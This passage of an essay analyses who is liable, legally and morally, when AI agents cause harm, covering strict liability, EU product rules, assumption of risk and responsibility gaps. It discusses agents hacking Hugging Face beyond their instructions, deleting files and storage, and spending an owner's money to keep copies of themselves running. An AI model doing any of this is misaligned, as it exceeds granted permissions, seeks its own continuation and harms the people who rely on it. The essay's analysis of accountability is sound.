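Some activities are so dangerous that anyone who carries them out is liable for the resulting harm, even if they were careful. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* applies this rule to activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that are not in common use. Blasting with dynamite meets both conditions, but driving fails the second because almost everyone does it.

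Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argued for applying this rule to advanced AI on 29 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Developers themselves say that models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If they are right, some risk to other people's systems remains however careful everyone is, as with dynamite. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the whole of the harm. Courts would no longer need to work out what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months.

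Porcaro calls the OpenAI attack "a perfect example", but it is an odd choice, because the legal test concerns the danger that remains even with reasonable care, and OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and didn't monitor its reasoning. A laboratory that isolated its agents properly, watched them, and still lost control of them would be better evidence.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon also limits the argument. Businesses everywhere now use agents for office work, so paying invoices with one is closer to driving than to blasting. Only a few organisations test how well an unfiltered model can hack, and a court could apply the rule to that testing alone. Porcaro also admits that courts developed the rule for injuries and property damage, not for stolen data or lost money, though a legislature could extend it to those losses.

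If strict liability did apply, it would make no difference whether an agent had followed its instructions. A demolition company can't defend itself by saying that a rock flew in a direction nobody intended. But, as in negligence, the harm has to be of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the danger of blasting is that debris or vibrations will cause damage, not that it will frighten animals.

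### Defective products and the new EU rules

Product law comes closest to treating unexpected behaviour as worse than a capability granted on purpose. A kitchen knife that cuts someone isn't defective, since knives are meant to cut, but a knife whose blade flies off the handle is defective.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies this idea to software. Anyone who develops software commercially counts as a manufacturer, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products first supplied or put into service after 8 December 2026 (the original text said 9 December, but this was corrected in May 2026). Earlier products stay under the previous rules.

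Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). Claimants sue under national law, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to rely on the old rules for longer.

Suppose a family buys an AI agent to keep its computer tidy, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. If the father told it to delete everything older than two years, the agent did what he asked, and the family would have to argue that a safe product would have checked first. If nobody told it to delete anything, the family could much more easily argue that the agent was defective.

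A court must take into account any ability of the product to go on learning, so the developer can't settle the matter by arguing that the agent picked up the habit after the sale, from watching the family delete old files. A manufacturer has a separate defence if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. A developer that can still send updates to the family's agent normally has that control.

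The developer may have a better chance with the development risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. In a 1997 case on the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not the usual practice in the industry.

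This standard is hard for developers of agents to meet. Researchers have published so many examples of agents taking unapproved shortcuts that no developer could now show that the general tendency was undiscoverable. The defence is more plausible for the assistant that learned before the pandemic to steer its owner towards restaurants. But the relevant knowledge includes what people could discover while the product remained within the manufacturer's control, so a developer still updating the assistant in 2021 would find the defence much harder to use. Member states may also, within limits, make manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered.

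The European Union has also made such cases easier to prove. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

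The family therefore doesn't have to show whether the developer rewarded the wrong behaviour, or rewarded the right behaviour but got an agent with the wrong goal. That distinction may matter for blame, but it doesn't affect liability under the directive, because in both cases the agent was unsafe and the photographs were lost.

Responsibility can also pass to a business that changes the agent. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Retraining an open model to do something the developer never planned for might be a substantial modification. Connecting an ordinary office agent to a mailbox probably wouldn't be, because developers expect customers to do that.

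The directive's main limitation is the kind of damage it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Hugging Face and PocketOS couldn't claim for their losses because they are companies. The wholesale firm's sixty employees couldn't claim for temporarily losing the use of their wages, because the directive doesn't cover that kind of loss.

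### California's statute and the chairman's hammer

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, added a section to the Civil Code that stops defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. When the governor signed the bill, its author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*).

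The statute does not create strict liability. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a supporter, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would not make a claimant's case easier to prove. The sixty employees would still need to show that the firm or the developer was careless, or find another ground for a claim.

The wording could cause trouble for Yao's idea of a frolic. If a claimant argued that a firm was vicariously liable for its agent, the firm would want to reply that the agent had stopped doing its job and gone off on its own, which sounds very like the defence the statute forbids. According to the committee's analysis, claimants must still prove every element of their case and defendants may answer them, so the firm could probably argue that the agent's conduct was outside the scope of its work. But the statute would bar the firm from arguing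 that the agent's independence alone was enough to clear it.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, thinks the word "rogue" is the problem. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He thought the audit trails in many of these incidents showed that agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He added that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026).

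Ferguson's description fits Anthropic's three incidents fairly well, because Anthropic had told Claude to break into a machine. It doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, where the instructions confined the agents to one weakness in a test program. His comparison also doesn't always make the user liable. If the head flies off a hammer, the injured person may have a better claim against the manufacturer than against the user.

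Ferguson's remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out, and he was not calling for strict liability. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that a company selling a tool with lawful uses is responsible for a customer's deception only if it knows, or has reason to know, what the customer will do. A rule based on instructions and knowledge works for people who misuse agents, but it is unclear how it applies when nobody instructed the agent to do what it did. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, so the agency may have to settle that question.

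### Is it fair to make careful people pay?

The obvious objection to strict liability is that it takes money from people who did nothing wrong. Huberman explains tort law as a way of repairing wrongs. On this account, someone who causes harm while respecting the limits on what people may do to one another has not wronged the victim. If a developer tested an agent as thoroughly as anyone could and it still did something nobody foresaw, making the developer pay treats bad luck as misconduct.

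But the victim did nothing wrong either, and the loss has to fall on somebody. The developer and the deployer chose to run the agent and expected to profit from it, while Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test. Paying compensation also needn't imply guilt. When a delivery company pays for an accident caused by a driver it chose and trained well, few people think worse of the company's managers. The fairness objection is therefore strong against punishment without fault but considerably weaker against compensation.

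The case for strict liability is mostly about incentives. Suppose an agent saves the wholesale firm $1,500 a year compared with paying a clerk. Without a payroll limit, there is a 10% chance each year that the agent spends the wages, which would cost the employees $30,000. A limit costing $1,200 a year would reduce the chance to 2%, and leaving it out would be negligent.

| | Cost of the limit | Expected loss to employees | Firm's expected cost under negligence | Firm's expected cost under strict liability |
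|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Limit | $1,200 | $600 | $1,200 | $1,800 |

The firm installs the limit under both rules. Under negligence, it then uses the agent, because the agent saves it $1,500 and costs it $1,200. Under strict liability, it keeps the clerk, because the agent would cost it $1,800. Keeping the clerk is better overall, since the agent would cost the firm and its employees $1,800 in total and save only $1,500. If the agent saved $2,500, the firm would use it under either rule, but only strict liability would compensate the employees when the limit failed.

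Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court would never think of. To win in negligence, a claimant normally has to identify something the defendant should have done. That is much harder when the flaw lies somewhere in months of training than when the system lacked a payment limit. A developer that must pay for the harm regardless of fault gains from any change to its training that reduces harm, even one no outsider knows about. It also has a reason to run fewer risky tests.

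On this reasoning, whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should pay for it. Gabison and Xian explain why this may be the company providing the agent: users often can't tell whether an agent is defective and couldn't repair it if they could. But it isn't always the provider. In Overdue bills, where the agent stays within its permissions and empties the account, the firm knows when its payroll is due and can set a limit. In Server bills, where the agent pays to keep itself running, the developer is better placed to find and remove the goal. The incentive argument therefore gives some support to moving liability towards the developer when nobody gave the agent its goal, though a limit set by the firm would have reduced the loss in that case too.

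Providers object that they can't estimate the risk because they don't know what customers will do with their agents. Gabison and Xian suggest that, once the law is clear about who is liable, providers and users agree by contract who bears the risk. A provider might charge more to a customer who wants an agent with access to a bank account. Such a contract can determine which of them finally bears the cost, but it can't take away the rights of a third party like Hugging Face that never signed it.

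No liability rule does much to deter a company that can't pay. A start-up with $2 million loses no more from a $50 million disaster than from a $2 million one, so it has little reason to spend money preventing the larger one. Compulsory insurance would help, particularly if insurers charged more for agents with a record of breaking rules.

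## Assumption of risk by users, deployers and bystanders

A developer or deployer that would otherwise be liable can sometimes argue that the injured party accepted the danger. This defence, called assumption of risk, depends on what the injured party knew beforehand, so it should work better for a capability granted on purpose than for behaviour nobody expected.

*Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Stein, 2022) explains that a US defendant must prove the claimant knew about the particular danger, appreciated its nature and extent, and freely accepted it. Most courts consider what the claimant actually understood, rather than what a reasonable person would have understood. For example, North Carolina's highest court held in 1919 that an electrician with over ten years' experience had accepted the risk of a fatal shock. In 1909, Montana's highest court held that a carpenter who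 died the same way had not accepted the risk, because he didn't know the work was unsafe.

### Express and implied acceptance

A person accepts a risk expressly by agreeing to bear it, usually in a signed waiver, and impliedly by going ahead despite knowing the danger. The classic case of implied acceptance is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), decided by the New York Court of Appeals. James Murphy broke his kneecap on "the Flopper", a moving belt at Coney Island that ran uphill and threw people off their feet. A jury found for him, but the court overturned the verdict. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that people who join in such a sport accept its dangers "so far as they are obvious and necessary". Murphy's party had watched other people fall before trying the ride, and its name above the gate was also a warning.

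Murphy also said he had landed on bare wood instead of padding. Cardozo thought this, if true, would have been a defect "not obvious or known", but the case had not gone to the jury on that basis.

In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), the Supreme Court of California divided implied assumption of risk into two forms. In primary assumption of risk, the defendant had no duty to protect the claimant from the danger. In secondary assumption of risk, the defendant breached a duty, but the claimant knowingly encountered the danger that the breach had created. Kendra Knight had told Michael Jewett not to play so rough during a casual game of touch football at a Super Bowl party in 1987. On the next play he knocked her down and stepped on her hand, and she eventually lost a finger. The court treated the case as primary assumption of risk and ruled against her.

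In 2012 the same court applied the primary form to bumper cars, in *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair*. The primary form has limits even in sport. In *Branco v. Kearny Moto Park, Inc.* (1995), a California appeals court held that the operator of a bicycle track had a duty not to use jumps whose design posed an extreme risk of injury. The primary form would be a poor fit for most AI agents. Cardozo thought the Flopper would have been pointless without the chance of a fall, but people don't buy a coding agent for the chance that it will delete their files. Disputes about agents are therefore more likely to involve the secondary form.

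### How comparative fault divides the loss

Secondary assumption of risk used to defeat a claim entirely, and so did any carelessness by the claimant, under the old rule of contributory negligence. In 1975 California replaced contributory negligence with comparative fault, which divides the loss among the parties in proportion to their fault. *Knight* confirmed that secondary assumption of risk is now part of this system. Stein reports that more than half of the states have rejected parts of the assumption of risk defence, mostly the secondary form. Massachusetts and Connecticut have abolished the whole defence by statute.

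Suppose a freelance programmer loses work worth $50,000 because a coding agent deletes the wrong folder. A jury finds that both she and the company selling the agent were careless, the company because it let the agent delete things outside the project. The amount she recovers depends on her share of the fault and on the state's rule.

| Rule | She is 40% at fault | She is 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
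| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Comparative fault, with no recovery for a claimant who is mostly at fault (as in Texas) | $30,000 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault (as in California) | $30,000 | $20,000 |

California's ban on the defence that an AI system acted autonomously does not affect this division. The programmer might face another obstacle, because courts sometimes deny compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, but the example still shows how the shares work.

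### Turning off the permission prompts

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command that could change something, and some have a mode that skips these prompts. Suppose the programmer switched this mode on after reading a warning that the agent could then delete files without asking. She knew about the danger, understood as a programmer how bad a deletion could be, and could have left the prompts on. This meets all three conditions, so a court could count her choice heavily against her when it divides the loss.

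Now suppose that instead of deleting files, the agent finds the login for her cloud account and rents $50,000 worth of servers to keep a copy of itself running. Assumption of risk requires knowledge of the particular danger, and the warning about deleted files did not cover this one, so she did not knowingly accept it. But comparative fault can take account of carelessness about dangers in general. The seller can still argue that she was careless to work without a prompt before each command, which might have stopped the agent. A jury might put her share of the fault at 15% instead of 40%, in which case she would recover $42,500.

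The same distinction matters for PocketOS. Its coding agent found a token that could delete storage volumes, and its founder says nobody at PocketOS knew the token could do that. If a court believed the founder, the hosting company could not show that PocketOS had accepted the danger. The hosting company could still argue that PocketOS should have checked what the token could do before leaving it in a file.

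The third condition, free acceptance, may be harder to meet than it looks. An employee whose manager orders her to skip the prompts to meet a deadline has hardly made a free choice. A user also has little choice if the agent interrupts so often that nobody could work with the prompts on, and the design of the prompts is then partly to blame for the user's decision to turn them off.

### A business that signs the terms

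Suppose the wholesale firm's contract for its invoice agent makes the firm responsible for everything the agent does and releases the developer from negligence claims. This is an express assumption of risk. At least forty-six states allowed such waivers in early 2022, according to Stein, but the waivers often cover only ordinary negligence, not gross negligence. Some courts also require the waiver to use the word "negligence".

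Courts refuse to enforce waivers that conflict with public policy. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a charitable research hospital had required a patient to give up any claim for future negligence before it would admit him. The Supreme Court of California held the release invalid because an agreement between a hospital and an incoming patient affects the public interest. The hospital argued that it should at least be able to exclude liability for its employees' negligence, but the court rejected this because a corporation can act only through other people.

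The firm would have trouble relying on *Tunkl*. A patient needs treatment and cannot bargain over the waiver form, whereas the firm could have bought a different agent or kept paying its bills by hand. *Tunkl* would be more useful to a patient whose hospital asked them to waive claims over an AI system that reads their scans.

A broad waiver can also cover dangers that the person signing it never thought of. In *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988), a young man signed a release before a scuba-diving class and died during the class. A California appeals court held that the release blocked his parents' negligence claim even if he hadn't known about the particular danger that killed him. A waiver the firm signed could therefore block its claim against the developer in Server bills, where the agent spends the firm's money to keep itself running, even if the firm didn't know the agent might do that.

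The sixty employees who go without wages never signed the developer's contract, so it doesn't bind them. If the firm had asked them to sign a waiver, a court would probably not have enforced it, because people who need their jobs can't easily refuse.

### People who accepted nothing

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) bases a theory of liability on the difference between people who choose to rely on an agent and outsiders. The first group includes a client who uses an AI tool instead of a lawyer. Outsiders include a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car and a patient whose doctor uses AI without mentioning it.

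People who choose an agent can check its work or use it less, and bearing some of the loss gives them an incentive to do so. Herbosch would reduce their compensation according to how well informed they were. Outsiders can't take precautions against a system they don't know about, so leaving the loss with them wouldn't make them more careful. The developer and the deployer should normally bear it instead.

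Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI's test, although it was less helpless than the cyclist because it knew that hackers attack companies like it and could strengthen its defences. But knowing about the risk of attack isn't the same as consenting to one, and Hugging Face had no chance to refuse the test. At most, OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face was careless about its security. That would be difficult, because the agents got in through flaws that nobody had known about.

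In a 2026 case in Munich, Google tried to answer a publishing house's complaint by relying on what its users knew. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, had wrongly described the publishing house as running subscription scams. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew "that information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted", according to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*. The Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction against Google on 28 May, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*.

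The court rejected this defence because an overview reads like a complete answer and carries no visible warning that it may be unreliable. It also held that the false claims were Google's own statements. German courts have treated ordinary search engines more leniently because the internet would be unusable without them, but the court saw no such need for AI overviews. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google told The Decoder the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. However, the court had found that they contained claims that appeared on none of the cited pages.

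The ruling is interim, and it concerns false statements under German law, not assumption of risk. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider the wider question in an appeal from a court in Hamm. Google's argument would also have had a problem under the US defence, because even if every user knew that the summaries were unreliable, the publisher had not accepted the risk of a false accusation. A clear warning might reduce the damage by making readers more sceptical, but it would not mean that the publisher had consented.

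### Whether anyone can accept the unknown

These cases seem to support the rule that a deployer can accept the known dangers of a power it granted, but can't knowingly accept behaviour that nobody had described. Stein writes that secondary assumption of risk would cover only the foreseeable risks of new AI. In Stein's farming example, an experienced mechanic knew that welding was dangerous, but that did not show he had accepted the risk of a fire from drilling into a particular machine. Cardozo likewise said that *Murphy* would have been a different case if the dangers had been "obscure or unobserved". Chamberlain (2026) goes further in *Risks Not Assumed*, arguing that harms from AI fall outside the defence altogether, partly because many people don't yet know the risks.

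One reply is that people can accept unpredictability itself. Everyone knows that agents sometimes do strange things, so a firm that uses one anyway has accepted the risk of an unpleasant surprise. *Murphy* gives this some support. Murphy complained that the belt had jerked without warning, but Cardozo answered that, with or without a jerk, "the risk at greatest was a fall". Murphy had accepted the risk of falling, so it didn't matter how the belt made him fall.

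The same reasoning applies quite well to a granted capability. The wholesale firm knew that its agent could make any number of payments of up to $10,000, so it could work out that the most it could lose was the whole account balance. The firm loses the same amount through the same power whether the money goes to suppliers, as in Overdue bills, or to a server company, as in Server bills. In Borrowed password and Server transfer, the firm believed that the payment software would stop any larger payment. It therefore did not accept the risk of a $180,000 payment, just as Murphy did not accept the risk of falling onto bare wood. So whether somebody granted the means may matter more to this defence than whether anybody chose the goal.

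*Murphy* also limits that conclusion, because Cardozo said the case would have been different if the dangers were so serious that people could assume somebody had taken precautions against them. A firm knows that an agent may pay the wrong bill, but it may reasonably assume that the developer has done something to stop the agent from spending money on its own survival. If so, the firm in Server bills accepted the risk of expensive mistakes but not of this behaviour.

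People can also accept a danger without giving up the right to sue, as a patient does who has an operation knowing that surgeons occasionally make careless mistakes. Simons, in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (2002), thinks it goes too far to deny compensation to everyone who knowingly and voluntarily confronts a risk. He describes two narrower situations in which the claimant's choice counts for more. In one, the claimant prefers the careless option to a careful one that the defendant could have offered, like a passenger who urges a driver to speed. In the other, the claimant insists on dealing with a defendant who could have refused, like a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a lift.

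The programmer who turned off the prompts is a little like the speeding passenger, because the seller offered a safer way of working and she preferred the faster one. The wholesale firm is different because nobody offered it an equally capable agent whose behaviour was fully predictable. It put up with the unpredictability without preferring it.

A warning that an agent "may behave unexpectedly" should therefore count for little, because it doesn't help the firm decide whether to set a payroll limit, require a second signature or keep the agent away from the bank account. Herbosch accepts that when developers can't fully predict a system, they can hardly inform its deployers fully. He concludes that deployers should owe more care as they learn more, and that developers need a reason to improve their systems as well as describe them.

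Stein would keep the defence but borrow from the rules on informed consent in medicine, giving more weight to what the company disclosed and what a reasonable person would have understood from it. The defence would then be easier to use against people who ignored a clear warning, and harder to use for a company that withheld its test results.

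## The responsibility gap and moral luck

The law can make a careful firm pay for what its agent did, but owing compensation isn't the same as deserving blame. Philosophers traditionally set two conditions for moral blame. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise and changed what happened. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, what they were bringing about. Some philosophers argue that when a learning machine does harm, nobody meets both conditions. They call this a responsibility gap. If they are right, a machine's unintended behaviour can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

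### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, because the manual describes what the machine will do and so gives her control over it. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Somebody who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. In some cases nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole, society bears the loss.

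The argument for a gap has three premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. Nobody can predict or control what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
3. The machine itself can't be responsible.

So when a learning machine does harm, nobody is responsible.

Matthias illustrates the premise about prediction with a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually reach the shortest possible waiting times, but it could not have predicted this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias also thinks society can't give up such machines, because simpler programs can't explore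 planets or control traffic.

Today's agents only partly fit this description. The lift keeps changing, but developers usually stop training a language model before they release it, so they can test the same model their customers will use. Even so, no test covers every situation. The CoinRun agent, for example, behaved as intended until researchers moved the coin.

Even in the lift example, the premise about prediction holds only for single events. The manufacturer can't predict a particular long wait, but it can estimate how often long waits will happen. Matthias dismisses this point in a footnote because a good average doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't fail. That is true, but people often answer for risks without knowing which one will cause harm.

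The premise about the machine gets more attention from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't mistaken them for anything else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
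- The commander would answer for an artillery shell that landed off target, but this weapon chose the target itself.
- The machine can't be a fitting object of punishment unless it can suffer in a way that people would find morally compelling.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

He compares them to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but can't bear full responsibility for them. I think the comparison counts against him, or at least against his view of the commander. If a warlord sends ten-year-olds into a village with rifles, most people would blame him for the killings that follow, and his inability to control the children makes his decision worse.

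### The wish to punish somebody

Lawyers can deal with compensation through strict liability or insurance, but Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, thinks punishment is harder. People who are harmed look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and deserving punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A robot lacks the mental capacities for any of these. Its makers may have those capacities but not be at fault, and they often work in large teams, so any remaining blame is divided among many people.

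People can direct their wish to punish at other targets. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

Danaher admits that somebody who believes strictly in deserved punishment could deny that there is a gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping punishment they deserve. The gap is between the punishment people want and what would be fair, and the danger is that they will punish a scapegoat or stop trusting the courts. Danaher also warns that companies could make robots more humanlike so that people blame the robots instead of them. Calling software "rogue" might have the same effect and cost much less.

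In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His argument is easier to accept when every option is terrible than when an AI agent handling invoices has spent the payroll money.

### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

One objection to the premise about control is that people can be to blame for a harm even if they had no control when it happened. A drunk driver who has passed out controls nothing when the car hits somebody, but he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame back to an earlier choice that the person controlled.

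In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) apply similar reasoning to a manager who puts a car on public roads while knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They think it is fair to blame the manager for a crash. They are less sure about the engineers who developed the technology, since engineers have less say in such decisions.

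Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. Responsibility for selling the lifts without warnings does differ from responsibility for one long wait, but it may be enough for blame. The wholesale firm also had a safer option, which was to keep paying its bills by hand.

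Tracing may assign blame too widely. Everyone who deploys a learning system chooses to do so, and nearly all of them know they can't fully predict its behaviour. If that were enough for blame, a hospital would be to blame whenever its diagnostic software missed a tumour, even if the software missed far fewer than its doctors did. Danaher considers and rejects a similar proposal, that creating any highly autonomous machine is reckless or grossly negligent. We don't treat the makers of other useful devices this way, and it would probably be unfair to blame designers for behaviour they couldn't reasonably have expected.

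Tracing can avoid this result if it requires a fault in the earlier choice. Unlike the drunk driver, a driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel did nothing wrong by choosing to drive, so we don't blame her, even though she knew that drivers occasionally fall ill. A deployer's choice is wrong if, for example, the risk was too high for the benefit, or the deployer skipped a cheap test or ignored a warning.

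In Server bills, where the agent spends the firm's money to keep itself running, the firm is therefore to blame for the missing wages if it carelessly left out a payroll limit. It is not to blame if it set the limit, ran a trial and watched the payments, but the agent got round these precautions in a way nobody could reasonably have expected.

Records help show which kind of firm it was. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute, points out that human decisions in battle have always been opaque, and that AI systems can record what information they considered and which options they rejected. An audit trail can provide evidence against a commander, but it can also show that the commander did nothing wrong, so better records don't guarantee somebody to blame.

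With this repair, tracing makes the gap much smaller but doesn't close it. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept the gap that remains. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare AI systems to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everybody has taken reasonable care. They would tolerate such failures only if engineers had made the risk as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves too much to engineers, who might honestly believe they had done enough when the public would reasonably disagree. That is a good reason to let other people help set the standard, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame for every failure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are unavoidable.

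### Control over a risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the premise that nobody controls what a learning machine does. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if the commander gave a certain order and would not happen otherwise.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether there is any risk of a bombing, since without the order the drone would bomb nothing. But the commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in some similar situations it would attack another target or none. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who switches on a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is obviously responsible, despite not controlling which victim dies.

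Himmelreich extends the argument from drones that mistake their targets to drones that form bad aims. He argues that the commander accepts both risks, and that anybody can foresee that a machine might go wrong. If so, it doesn't matter whether an agent's goal was emergent. I think he is right about control but assumes too much about knowledge. The finance manager can expect an agent to pay the wrong supplier occasionally without foreseeing that it might buy servers to keep itself running. Courts face the same problem when they decide how specifically a defendant must have foreseen a harm.

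He concludes only that the commander is answerable, meaning the commander must explain the decision and perhaps apologise. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on things like the evidence available and whether the risk was worth taking. In one of his examples, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team must answer for that decision even if it was right.

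*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that the gap exists. An interview with Tigard, Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, distinguishes three "faces" of responsibility: attribution, accountability and answerability. Roughly, an action is attributable to people if it reflects their character or commitments, they are accountable if others may fairly blame them, and they are answerable if they owe others their reasons. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not another, so somebody may have to explain an unforeseeable harm even if nobody is to blame for it.

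In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon add that much of this debate repeats older ones in the theory of responsibility, including one about the significance of reactions such as resentment. That is a reason to doubt that AI has created a new kind of problem, but old problems can become more common when millions of people use AI agents.

### Four gaps with different remedies

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that gaps exist, but they object to the conclusion that "nobody is responsible" because it treats four kinds of responsibility as one. They attribute the gaps to complicated organisations as well as to learning machines. The remedies below follow from their proposal for "meaningful human control".

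| What is missing | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: somebody who is fairly to blame | An automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Ensure that at least one person understands the system's limits and knows that others may hold them responsible |
| Moral accountability: people who can explain their decisions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient why an AI tool led her to a diagnosis | Make sure that users understand how the tool works and what their own role is |
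| Public accountability: officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes about welfare benefits | Keep public officials able to understand the system and answer for it |
| Active responsibility: people who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | A manager thinks only about a product's technical benefits | Give people the knowledge, opportunity and motivation to prevent harm |

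A remedy for one responsibility gap may do little for another. If engineers can explain a system only after an accident, their explanation doesn't show that anybody could have prevented the accident. No-fault compensation helps victims, but it may draw attention away from preventing the next accident.

The distinction is useful in judging the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' unpredictability doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Letting it continue looks more like a failure of active responsibility, because the staff had a warning and the power to act on it.

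### Taking responsibility without being at fault

A volunteer could also fill the gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do. The proposal rejects the premise that responsibility requires control and relies on the person's agreement instead.

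An innocent person doesn't become blameworthy in the ordinary sense by offering to take the blame. Punishing people for their position alone can also be unjust. Danaher cites the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

But people can voluntarily take on duties, such as explaining what happened, compensating the victims and fixing the cause. Anthropic did something similar when it treated itself as solely responsible for fixing the causes of its three incidents.

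Taking responsibility can also be a natural reaction to having caused harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014) explains in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that Williams thought we would expect this driver to feel something like self-reproach, even if he was sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed. Williams called the feeling agent-regret. A bystander may be just as sorry that the child died, but only the driver can regret having done it. A careful finance manager might similarly want to apologise to sixty unpaid colleagues, and nobody should treat the apology as an admission of carelessness.

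### Two firms with the same agent

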